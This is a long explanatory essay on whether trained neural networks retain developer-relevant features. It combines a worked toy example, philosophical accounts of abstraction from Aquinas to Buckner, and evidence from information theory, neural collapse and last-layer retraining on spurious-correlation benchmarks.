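# Do neural networks keep the features their developers care about?

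## What a network represents, and what it means to keep a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. A computer tunes these constants on examples until the function turns inputs, such as chest scans or passages of text, into the outputs its developers want, such as diagnoses or the next word. In between, the network produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Nobody chooses what these numbers represent, but developers often need to know. A hospital may want to be sure that a network that sorts scans by urgency still represents a small fracture internally, and a company may want to know whether a language model's intermediate numbers differ between true and false statements. Interpretability is the field that studies such questions by examining the inside of trained networks as well as their outputs.

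Whether a network "keeps" a property like the fracture depends a good deal on what "keep" means. Different meanings give different answers even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Layers, activations and the training objective

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes the standard arrangement. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone). The result is the unit's activation. For one input, the activations of a layer with *d* units form a list of *d* numbers, which is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

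Machine-learning researchers, using the word loosely, call this list the layer's representation of the input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that in the loosest sense any non-constant function of the data represents the data. Many philosophers require more than that, but the loose sense is convenient here because it leaves open what information the numbers carry.

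To train a network, developers supply examples, each an input *x* with a right answer *y*, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output f(x) falls from *y*. An algorithm then changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the examples. This average is the training objective, sometimes with a general penalty added, for instance on large weights. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, notes that the examples directly specify what the output layer must do, but not what the other layers must do.

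A network is under indirect pressure to keep some features. If the right answer depends on a property of the input, the layers before the output must pass on enough information about that property to produce the answer. They don't have to preserve anything else. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two networks with matching outputs need only have preserved the target of the task, and each may have discarded different parts of the remaining information. These remaining properties are called "nuisance variables", and they may include the one a developer wants to check.

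### Features, and the directions that carry them

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment, and sometimes to mean the part of the network that responds to it. Philosophers have long separated the two as the content of a representation and its vehicle. It is safest to reserve "feature" for the property and to say "feature direction" for the thing inside the network. This keeps the question of which properties a network registers separate from the question of how it encodes them.

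Researchers also disagree about which properties to call features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features as the smallest independent units of a network's representations, whether or not these match any human concept. That definition suits someone cataloguing what a network contains, but a developer usually starts with a particular property in mind. A developer-relevant feature is a property that the people who build or oversee a system need the system to register, and it may or may not be one of the network's smallest units.

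How could a list of numbers carry a feature? One simple way is for the feature to shift the activations by the same amount in the same direction, whatever else the input contains. The best-known illustration comes from lists of numbers that networks learned for single words: subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests a direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace how a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues popularised the general claim. The linear representation hypothesis states that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as a sum:

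activations(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + f₃(x)·φ₃ + …

Here f₁(x) measures how much feature 1 is present in the input *x*, and φ₁ is its feature vector. The direction of φ₁ in activation space is the feature direction, and its length gives how strongly the network encodes the feature.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature. Lee and colleagues list experiments in which language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. There is a lot of evidence that the hypothesis holds for many features, from the sentiment of film reviews to the latitude of cities, but this weaker claim is nearly impossible to refute because any exception can count as a feature it never covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. The choice of feature made a large difference in a network trained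 on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted probes, small models that predict a property from activations, to tell black stones from white, and accuracy was only 62–75%. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% in one of the middle layers.

### The two-property example

Suppose every input has two properties, *a* and *b*. Each is either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The developer cares about *a*, but the network is trained only to output *b*. Layer one stores the pair (3*b*, *a*), layer two stores the single number 3*b* + *a*, and layer three stores only *b*, which is the output.

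| a | b | Layer one | Layer two | Layer three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | (−3, +1) | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (+3, −1) | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | (+3, +1) | 4 | +1 |

In layer one, *a* is easy to read because it is the second number. Layer two still fully preserves *a*, since the four combinations give four different values. Someone who knows the scheme can recover it by subtracting 3 from a positive value or adding 3 to a negative one. A single threshold can't recover it, because *a* alternates between −1 and +1 as the layer-two value rises through −4, −2, 2 and 4. The best threshold gets three of the four cases right, or 75%, for instance by guessing +1 for everything above −3. Layer three contains no information about *a*. Each value of *b* goes with both values of *a*, so any guess is right half the time, and no later processing can recover *a*.

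Layer two is a slightly awkward case for the linear representation hypothesis. It stores both properties in just the way the formula asks, as a weighted sum with feature vectors 3 and 1, and yet no linear rule gets *a* out again. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) accordingly splits the hypothesis into the claim that layers represent features linearly and the claim that linear operations can access them afterwards. Layer two satisfies only the claim about storage. (It is also a miniature case of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.)

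### Six senses of "keep"

The example is enough to define the senses that matter.

- A feature is *present* in a representation if the numbers carry information about it, in whatever form, as layers one and two do for *a* and layer three does not.
- A feature is *strongly represented* if it accounts for a large share of the variation in the numbers; in layers one and two *b* accounts for 90% of the variance and *a* for 10%.
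- A feature is *readable* if a simple rule recovers it, as the rule "take the second number" recovers *a* from layer one while no single threshold recovers it from layer two.
- A feature is *used* if changing it in the representation, with everything else held fixed, changes the output; reversing *a* in layer one moves layer two from 4 to 2 or from −4 to −2, the sign stays put, and the output is still *b*.
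- A feature is *included in a complete account* if a description that reproduces the representation without error has to mention it; a description of layer two as 3b is off by 1 every time, and the part left over is *a*.
- A feature is *lasting* if it survives further training in whichever of these senses the developer relies on; a penalty on large weights could shrink *a* in layer one to nothing without costing the network one right answer.

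Baker and colleagues give a partly similar list. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable and whether the system uses it. Their example of useful information in an unusable format is the signal that leaves the retina, from which an object's identity can in principle be recovered, but only after a lot more processing. Layer two is a simpler example of the same problem. Baker and colleagues judge usefulness by the system's own goals, so the texture of the walls is useless to a rat that only wants to get through a maze. A developer-relevant feature, however, is useful for someone else's goals, and the network's task may not require it at all.

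A network can rely on a feature that it represents weakly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a small network to report two properties of its input, one simple to compute and one complicated, and it reported both perfectly on new data. Yet just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. How strong a feature is also depends on which representations one treats as equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ on this question. If stretching an axis makes no difference, then (3b, a) and (b, a) are the same representation, but the factor of 3 matters a great deal to a method that looks for the largest variation.

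Whether a network uses a feature may depend on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a specified task. The paper objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general. Tying use to a task is still helpful for developers, because it reminds them that an unused feature can become useful later. If the network above gained a second output that depended on *a*, layer one could supply *a*.

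Masip and colleagues describe two ways further training can damage a feature. Its vector can shrink until the feature fades out, or it can turn while later layers still read the old direction. If the turned vector has not begun to overlap with others, the information is intact, and developers can repair the loss by realigning the readout. Realignment can't recover a feature that has faded completely, because that layer no longer represents it.

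### Why a correct output settles none of these

The network in the example gives the right answer for every input. So would a network whose first layer stored *b* alone, or one whose first layer stored (b, 100a). Testing their answers can't distinguish the three, even though *a* is absent from one network's first layer and dominates another's. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, explains, however, that two networks with different outputs must have different representations in some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference.

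Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in a network simple enough to analyze exactly. The network multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ transforms the hidden representation but leaves every output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. In one demonstration, on a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that made the items' hidden representations trace the outline of an elephant. In another, they let the weights drift at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer soon failed, though the network's outputs did not change.

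Braun and colleagues constructed the elephant solutions deliberately, and ordinary training should not be expected to produce them. They also proved that in the solutions with the smallest weights, the task and the data fix how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer. They think it plausible that standard training leans towards these smallest-weight solutions. That is only partly good news, because these solutions also drop every part of the input that the task does not need. In the two-property example, with *b* as the target, the smallest-weight solution does not store *a*.

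Trained networks with the same output can differ just as sharply inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the conventional way to copy that image. In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. In the copy, the symmetry does not appear until the output, and changing a weight produces a meaningless distortion. These are tiny networks that draw one image each, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise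 that the finding extends to large models. The comparison does show that a network can draw a symmetrical picture flawlessly without encoding the symmetry in any layer before the output.

Correct answers are better evidence that a network represents *a* when it is trained to output *a* itself. If *a* and *b* vary independently in the test data, correct answers show that information about *a* reaches the output, but not how strongly each layer encodes it, in what form, or whether it will survive the next round of training. In real data, features rarely vary independently. If *a* and *b* agreed in every training and test example, a network that stored only *b* would also score perfectly on *a* until it received an input in which the two differed.

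## Two kinds of abstraction: excluding and leaving unspecified

Layer three of the two-property example contains no information about *a*, but it doesn't follow that the layer treats its inputs as lacking *a*. Philosophers worked out why long ago, in answer to a puzzle about general concepts such as "horse".

### The horse with no particular colour

Long (2006), in *Realism and Abstraction in Economics*, describes a puzzle about general concepts and two unattractive conclusions it invites. The concept "horse" applies to both brown and black horses, so it can't be the concept of a brown horse or of a black one. It seems that it must be the concept of a horse with no particular colour, but every horse has a particular colour. Either general concepts misdescribe everything they apply to, or, as Plato held, they refer instead to immaterial Forms, such as a Form of Horse that ordinary horses imperfectly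 resemble.

Aristotle avoided this problem by treating abstraction as a matter of attention. Someone who thinks about horses in general attends to what horses share and ignores the rest. He compared this with geometry, where a geometer has to draw a triangle of some definite size but doesn't use the size in the proof. The drawn triangle is fully specific, and its generality comes from how the geometer uses it.

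Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, made this idea more exact in *On Being and Essence*, where he distinguishes two meanings of the word "body". It can mean a thing that has three dimensions *and nothing further*. This meaning excludes life, so a body in this sense is only one part of an animal, and the whole animal also includes a soul. "Body" can also mean a thing that has three dimensions *whatever else it may be*, alive or not. In this sense the whole animal is a body, and "body" names its genus, the wider kind to which it belongs.

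One way to tell the meanings apart is to check whether the word is true of the whole thing, since a whole is never identical with one of its parts. Aquinas applies this test to "humanity" and "man". "Humanity" covers only what makes someone human. It excludes the particular flesh and bones that make Socrates this man, so Socrates is not a humanity. "Man" leaves the flesh and bones unspecified without excluding them, so Socrates as a whole is a man. The same reasoning explains why Aquinas won't say whether human nature, considered just as such, is one or many. If being many belonged to it, it could not be one in Socrates, and if being one belonged to it, Socrates and Plato would share a single nature.

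Aquinas returned to the subject in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 85. The mode and order of understanding*). He considers the objection that we are mistaken whenever we understand a thing otherwise than it is, so abstract thought about material things must be mistaken, since they do not exist in the abstract. He replies that "otherwise" is ambiguous. It is a mistake about an apple to judge that its colour is not in it or exists apart from it, but a person can think about the colour without thinking about the apple and not be mistaken, because only the person's way of thinking is different. Similarly, a person sees the apple's colour without its smell, though both are in the apple.

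Armand Maurer, a modern translator of Aquinas, gives the usual names for the two kinds in a note that Long quotes. Precision is the mode of abstraction "by which we cut off or exclude something from a notion". Abstraction without precision "includes the whole thing, though implicitly and indeterminately". In Long's words, some of a thing's actual characteristics are "specified as absent" in a precisive abstraction and "absent from specification" in a non-precisive one.

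The formula blurs a distinction that Aquinas's examples preserve. "Humanity" is precisive by Maurer's definition, and its meaning excludes flesh and bones, but people who use the word aren't claiming that Socrates has none. A falsehood arises only when someone identifies Socrates with his humanity. The judgment that the apple's colour is not in the apple, however, is false from the start. Long describes precisive abstraction as falsifying its object, which fits the judgment about the apple better than it fits the word "humanity". The difference matters for networks because a list of activations is more like a word than a judgment, since there is no claim about the input until something uses the list to make one.

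### Omitting a detail and replacing it with a false one

Long used the distinction to address a dispute in economics. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman argued that a good theory has to be unrealistic. It explains a lot with a little, so it has to ignore most of the circumstances, which makes its assumptions false as descriptions. He wrote that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include details no critic wants, such as the eye colour of every trader.

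Long replies that leaving eye colour out of a theory doesn't make the theory false. The model of perfect competition, by contrast, falsely stipulates that all buyers and sellers have complete information, which rules out the errors that real businesses make. Friedman treats the harmless omission and the false stipulation as the same thing. On Long's view, realism in this sense doesn't come in degrees. "Cujo is a dog" is less specific than "Cujo is a Saint Bernard", but it is just as true of Cujo.

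Philosophers of science often call the false stipulation an idealisation, and falling bodies show how it differs from abstraction. The distance an object falls from rest in time *t* is

distance = ½gt² + (whatever the other forces contribute)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who leaves the bracket blank has abstracted from air resistance. Someone who writes zero in it has idealised. With the bracket blank, the law is still true of a feather in a gale: the feather ends up lower, by ½gt², than it would have been without gravity. Long adds a qualification for cases in which gravity itself brings another force into play, as when an object falls, hits an obstacle and rebounds.

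Long is right that Friedman's inference fails, because a theory can be abstract without being false. But this may not damage the practice Friedman was defending. In *Economic Methodology*, Friedman's son David, also an economist, replied to a talk of Long's that the test of a simplified model is whether it predicts facts that nobody used in building it. Curve fitting can account for known facts, but it is unlikely to keep passing that test. This is a good defence of simplified models, though it doesn't address the difference between omitting a feature and denying it. A model can also predict well for a while for the wrong reason. Long imagines a theory that a constant force in the universe produces one Tolkien film a year. Its predictions would have been correct in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and wrong in 2004.

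Long also doesn't want to ban idealisation. Economists of the Austrian school, which he defends, often imagine Robinson Crusoe alone on his island because a few factors are easier to understand in isolation. They use the fiction to learn how those factors work in real economies, where many others also operate. Other philosophers give unrealistic models a larger role. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, Mäki takes on the challenge of giving a realist account of a discipline that depends on them.

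Long's own example of a non-precisive law is that a minimum wage makes unemployment higher than it would otherwise have been, whatever other factors are at work. David Friedman describes a case in which it doesn't. Suppose a firm is the only employer of unskilled labour in its area. It hires fewer people than it could, because hiring more would push up the wage it has to pay. If the government sets a minimum wage at the level a competitive market would produce, hiring more people no longer raises the wage, so the firm hires more. Long's law doesn't mention the number of employers, so it seems to leave that open, but it depends on there being more than one. An omission can therefore work as an exclusion even if nobody intended it. We can check whether it does by varying the omitted feature and seeing whether the statement still holds.

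### What a concept contains implicitly

Aquinas says that "body", taken as a genus, implicitly contains everything in an animal. But someone told that there is a body in the next room still doesn't know whether it is alive, so in what sense does the concept contain life?

Long borrows a comparison from the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. In the equation 2a = a + a, the letter must have some value but may have any, and nobody can work out which from the equation. Similarly, the concept "horse" requires a horse to have some colour but permits any, and one has to look at the horse to find out which. Implicit content is real in the sense that it affects what a concept applies to and what one can consistently add to it, but the concept doesn't store the missing details.

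Aquinas seems to accept this. He writes in the chapter at New Advent that someone who knows a thing only as an animal has merely potential knowledge of what kind of animal it is. His example is a figure in the distance, which an observer recognises first as a body, then as an animal, then as a man and finally as Socrates. The observer learns the rest by getting a better view, and could not have worked it out by thinking more about the first glimpse.

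### Abstraction as tolerance of irrelevant variation

John Locke seemed to think that abstraction always takes something away. He wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the passage. He and David Hume held that people reason with one or more particular triangles that stand for the rest, much as Aristotle's geometer does. On their account, the reasoner ignores the triangle's size and angles without removing anything from the image.

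Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that each side was partly right, and that deep convolutional networks show how the two views fit together. These networks have many layers, are widely used to recognise objects in pictures, and alternate two operations. In the first, the network slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch contains, say, a vertical edge. The second operation, pooling, takes a group of neighbouring sums and passes on only the largest. If four neighbouring sums are 0, 7, 1 and 0, the result is 7, and it is still 7 if the edge moves one place and the sums become 0, 1, 7 and 0. Later filters work on the pooled numbers and respond to angles, then to shapes, then to whole objects.

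Images of the same chair from the front and from behind have little in common as grids of pixels. After enough rounds of filtering and pooling, a network's activations for the two images are close together, and further from its activations for a table. Position, size and rotation are nuisance variables when the task is to tell chairs from tables, and Buckner uses this idea to define degrees of abstraction. One format is more abstract than another if it better handles the nuisance variation that interferes with a given set of classification tasks.

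Buckner credits pooling, which looks like plain subtraction, with the "leaving out" that the early empiricists never explained. But he also cites experiments by Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that information about nuisance properties was most accessible in the deepest layers of networks trained to recognise objects. Those layers can't contain more of this information than the picture did, but they can make it easier to extract. Another team extracted the style of a painting from the activations of a network trained only to recognise objects, not style. They could then redraw a photograph of a row of buildings in the manner of Van Gogh.

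Layer one of the two-property example shows how a network can tolerate variation in a property and still retain the property. The layer stores (3*b*, *a*). A rule that uses only the first number gives the same answer whether *a* is +1 or −1, but *a* is still there in the second number. Tolerance describes how a system sorts its inputs, so a system that tolerates variation in a property may either keep that property or destroy it.

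Buckner acknowledges that pooling destroys some detail, which makes it hard to run a network backwards and produce a picture of a chair from the abstract representation. The maximum, 7, could have come from any of the four positions. One remedy is to fill in whatever is most likely in general, for instance by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar contrast. The result may be a plausible chair, but the filled-in detail comes from the assumption, not the original picture.

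One of several objections to Buckner's account goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's writing on empiricist theories. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. To say which resemblance matters, one already needs the concept of colour or of shape, so those concepts can't come from grouping things by resemblance. Labels partly answer this objection for a network that learns from labelled pictures, because they determine which resemblances count. But they don't show that the network has a concept in the demanding sense, one that different people can share and use in logical reasoning. Buckner explicitly sets that sense aside and claims only to explain how a system forms its own categories.

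Buckner gives more attention to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered by a little noise that people barely notice but that leads a network to give a wrong label with high confidence. He suggests that these unnatural images may not matter for his purpose of explaining in general terms how mammals recognise things. This is reasonable, but the images matter a lot for developers because they show that the variation a network tolerates can differ from the variation people consider irrelevant. The definition of nuisance variation should also make developers cautious, since it counts variation as a nuisance only relative to a set of tasks, so a small fracture is nuisance variation for a network trained only to detect pneumonia.

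### Whether an activation can exclude anything

"Precisive" and "non-precisive" are not settled terms for describing neural networks, and what follows is an interpretation. Aquinas never thought that abstract thoughts were indeterminate objects. Pasnau explains in *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas* that, for Aquinas, being abstract is a way of representing things, not a way of existing. Aquinas gives the example of a statue that represents several people. The statue is one particular piece of matter, and it is common to those people only in what it represents. An activation could therefore be abstract in this sense even though it is an exact number and not indeterminate in the way the concept "horse" is.

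Layer three is like the statue. Its value can be exactly +1 for two different inputs, one with *a* = −1 and *b* = +1, and one with both equal to +1. To see whether this number excludes *a*, suppose a developer adds a later stage that must output the product of *a* and *b*. One version receives only layer three, and its designer has assumed that *a* is always −1, so it outputs −*b*. Another version takes *b* from layer three and *a* from layer one, through a connection that skips the layers in between.

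| a | b | Layer three | Correct product | Version that assumes a = −1 | Version that gets a from layer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The version with the built-in assumption excludes *a* by treating every input as though *a* were −1, so it is wrong whenever *a* is +1, which is half the time. The version with the extra connection is always right. Layer three contains the same numbers in both versions, so whether *a* is excluded depends on what the rest of the system does with those numbers.

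The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a network reports whether a scan shows pneumonia, and its output contains no information about fractures. If the reporting software fills the empty field with "no fracture", it turns an omission into a false statement about some patients. If it instead writes "not assessed" and sends the scan to a radiologist, it leaves the question open. A developer can find out which kind of software the hospital has by applying the test that the minimum-wage law failed, which is to vary the omitted property and check whether the report is still true.

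Unlike a person thinking "horse", who can usually go and look at the horse, a later layer has no access to the scan unless the designers connected it to the scan or to an earlier layer that still carries the information. Without such a connection, the layer can at best avoid relying on a false assumption about *a*, because it can't recover *a* itself.

### Two readings of "omits nothing"

Under Maurer's definition, abstraction without precision excludes nothing and includes the whole thing. Applied to a network, this could easily seem to mean that no information is lost. It could mean two quite different things.

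It could mean that every distinction remains recoverable, so that two inputs can have the same representation only if they agree in every property at issue. Layers one and two of the example pass this test, but layer three fails it. The concept "horse" would also fail, because it doesn't distinguish brown horses from black ones.

Or it could mean that the concept applies to the whole thing and can be specified further without contradiction. "Horse" meets this condition because it is true of the whole brown horse, and "brown" can be added to it. The number in layer three also meets it when read as the concept "*b* is +1". That concept is true of two kinds of input, (*a*, *b*) = (−1, +1) and (+1, +1), and learning *a* narrows them down to one. The version that assumes *a* = −1 goes wrong because it excludes (+1, +1) without any information about the input.

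Aquinas needs only this second meaning. He wanted to explain how a general concept could be true of a particular thing, and a concept can be true of a thing without storing its details.

A system can also satisfy the recoverability requirement and still misdescribe its input. Layer two keeps every distinction, but a later stage that reads *a* from it with a single threshold at −3 will output *a* = +1 when the value is 2 and the true answer is −1.

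Knowing that a representation leaves a property unspecified therefore gives a developer little assurance. If the property is whether there is a fracture, the representation is equally compatible with either answer. For the fracture to appear in the diagnosis, the information must still be recoverable from the representation or reach the later stages by another route.

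## Whether the information is still there

Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another, such as how much a layer's activations reveal about whether a scan shows a fracture. Researchers can calculate this exactly for a toy network, but for a real one the result depends heavily on how they estimate it. The most convincing evidence therefore comes from a cruder test, in which researchers try to recover the feature from the activations.

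### Mutual information and irreversible loss

Before anyone looks at a layer of the two-property example, *a* is equally likely to be +1 or −1. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. The general formula for uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of the property A. The mutual information between the property and a representation Z is the average drop in uncertainty about A once Z is known:

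I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

Knowing the output of layer one or layer two leaves no uncertainty about *a*, so each layer has 1 − 0 = 1 bit of mutual information with *a*. Knowing the output of layer three leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so its mutual information with *a* is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

| | Layer one | Layer two | Layer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about *a* | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
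| Information about *b* | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the whole input | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of the best single threshold for *a* | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Mutual information ignores format, so layers one and two get the same score for *a* despite the difference in the last row.

The figures for *a* run 1, 1, 0, and they could never rise again. If a network computes Z from Y alone, and Y from the input X alone, then

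I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for any property of the input as well as for the whole input. Anyone who has Y can compute Z from it, so anything that can be learned from Z can also be learned from Y. The only exception in a network is where a connection skips past Y, because Z then has another source of information.

If a classifier can recover a feature from a layer's activations alone, those activations must contain information about the feature. Most of the experiments below rely on this inference.

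### Why the measure is slippery in real networks

Suppose layer three stored *b* + 0.001*a* instead of *b*. Its four possible values would be −1.001, −0.999, 0.999 and 1.001. Because these are all different, the layer would carry the full bit about *a*, but rounding the values to two decimal places would remove it.

Real networks have this problem on a large scale. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a layer with real-valued activations and no randomness gives each of a finite set of inputs its own point, and so loses no information. (This is usually true, but the original layer three is an exception.) To get an informative answer, researchers add noise or round the activations, but the result then depends on how much noise or rounding they use. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids this guesswork by studying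 networks whose numbers are so coarse that the mutual information can be calculated exactly. It uses such networks because, it argues, even ordinary 32-bit numbers may be too precise for any loss to appear.

Estimates can also contradict the theory. Spiridonov and colleagues mention an analysis of VGG16, an image network, in which the data processing inequality held for all but one layer. Since the inequality is a theorem, the apparent violation in that layer must come from the estimation method.

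### The information bottleneck

These difficulties matter because of an influential theory on which training itself throws information away. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed analysing networks through the information bottleneck, a trade-off between two quantities. A good representation T should reveal as much as possible about the right answer Y and as little as possible about everything else in the input X. Formally, it minimises

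I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y)

where the number β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. With *b* as the answer, every layer of the two-property example has 1 bit about Y. Layers one and two hold 2 bits about the input and layer three holds only 1, so layer three is the ideal bottleneck. It is ideal precisely because it has dropped *a*. If training generally pushed networks towards this ideal, developers should expect to lose any feature that the right answers don't depend on.

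Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks went through a short fitting phase, during which information about the answer rose, and then a much longer compression phase, during which information about the input fell. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a 2018 study that replaced the original activation function with ReLU, a common one that turns negative sums into zero, and saw fitting but no compression. The 2019 paper's own estimators did find compression, though it concedes that all such information values are highly sensitive to the estimation method. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several more studies that saw both phases, some of them with ReLU.

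*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results inconsistent and cites a finding that deep linear networks can perform well on new data without compressing. According to *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), researchers had verified the two phases only in tiny networks or in special ones where the calculation is tractable, which is thin support for a general law about training.

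Part of the disagreement may be about what to call compression. Both the review and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* describe work that ties the measured drop in information to a geometric change, in which activations for similar inputs move closer together. This happens when (3*b*, *a*) turns into (3*b*, 0.001*a*). Someone who adds noise before measuring will report that *a* has vanished, while someone who doesn't will report no loss. For a developer who cares about *a*, the feature is still there, but a little noise would destroy it.

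Spiridonov and colleagues measure how well one can undo each layer, rather than measuring mutual information. In nine convolutional networks, they cut small patches from the input to each layer and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output at that spot. The score is the share of the patch's variance that the reconstruction recovers. In seven of the nine networks, the reconstruction was almost perfect at the first layer, but the score had dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last (counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position). Training was not the main cause of the drop. Trained weights preserved less than random ones on average in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine plus four trained on smaller images), but the average gap was never much more than 0.1. The number of directions of variation a layer receives, compared with its number of outputs,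 was a better predictor of the score.

These scores are lower bounds, because a more powerful decoder recovers more. They can also mislead someone who cares about one faint feature. In layer one of the example, the variance is 9 for 3*b* and 1 for *a*. The best linear decoder for reconstructing layer one scores 0.82 from layer two and 0.90 from layer three, even though layer three has lost *a* completely. Layer three scores higher because it keeps *b*, which accounts for most of the variance, in a cleaner form.

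### Neural collapse

A more specific reason to expect loss comes from what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last-layer activations for examples of one class then gather around a single point, the class average. They named this neural collapse. (It has three further parts, which concern the arrangement of the averages and the classifier.)

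Complete collapse would erase every difference within a class. In the two-property example with *b* as the label, (+3, +1) and (+3, −1) would both become (+3, 0). If a hospital's network had a single "urgent" class, a fracture and a punctured lung would end up at the same point, and nothing downstream could separate them.

Training approaches complete collapse but may not reach it, and a small remaining difference can still carry the whole bit of information. The effect also concerns the last layer before the output, so earlier layers may keep what that layer loses. And collapse on the training examples doesn't imply collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding on training data but shows that it fails on test images, for a standard network trained on small photographs in ten classes. The test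 result is the relevant one for a deployed network, which sees only new inputs.

Collapse may not occur in ordinary training runs. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tracked collapse on two image tasks and two text tasks, using a measure that compares the spread within classes with the spread between class averages and reaches zero at full collapse. The measure dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps.

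### Retraining only the last layer

The most direct evidence about lost features comes from networks that seem not to have learned the intended feature. A core feature is the property that defines the right answer, and a spurious feature is one that is only correlated with it in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that networks often learn the spurious feature faster when it is the stronger of the two. Researchers had tended to assume that a network that relies on a spurious feature represents the core one poorly.

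Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested that assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore do well on average by relying on the background. To detect this, researchers group the test images by bird and background and report the accuracy on the worst group.

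The method, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way on the biased data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Fit a new last layer, a simple linear classifier, on a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common.

Each number in the new layer says how much weight one frozen activation gets. The procedure can't add anything to the activations themselves.

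| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negations such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

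The averages fall because they give each group its share of the training data, where the spurious feature really was helpful.

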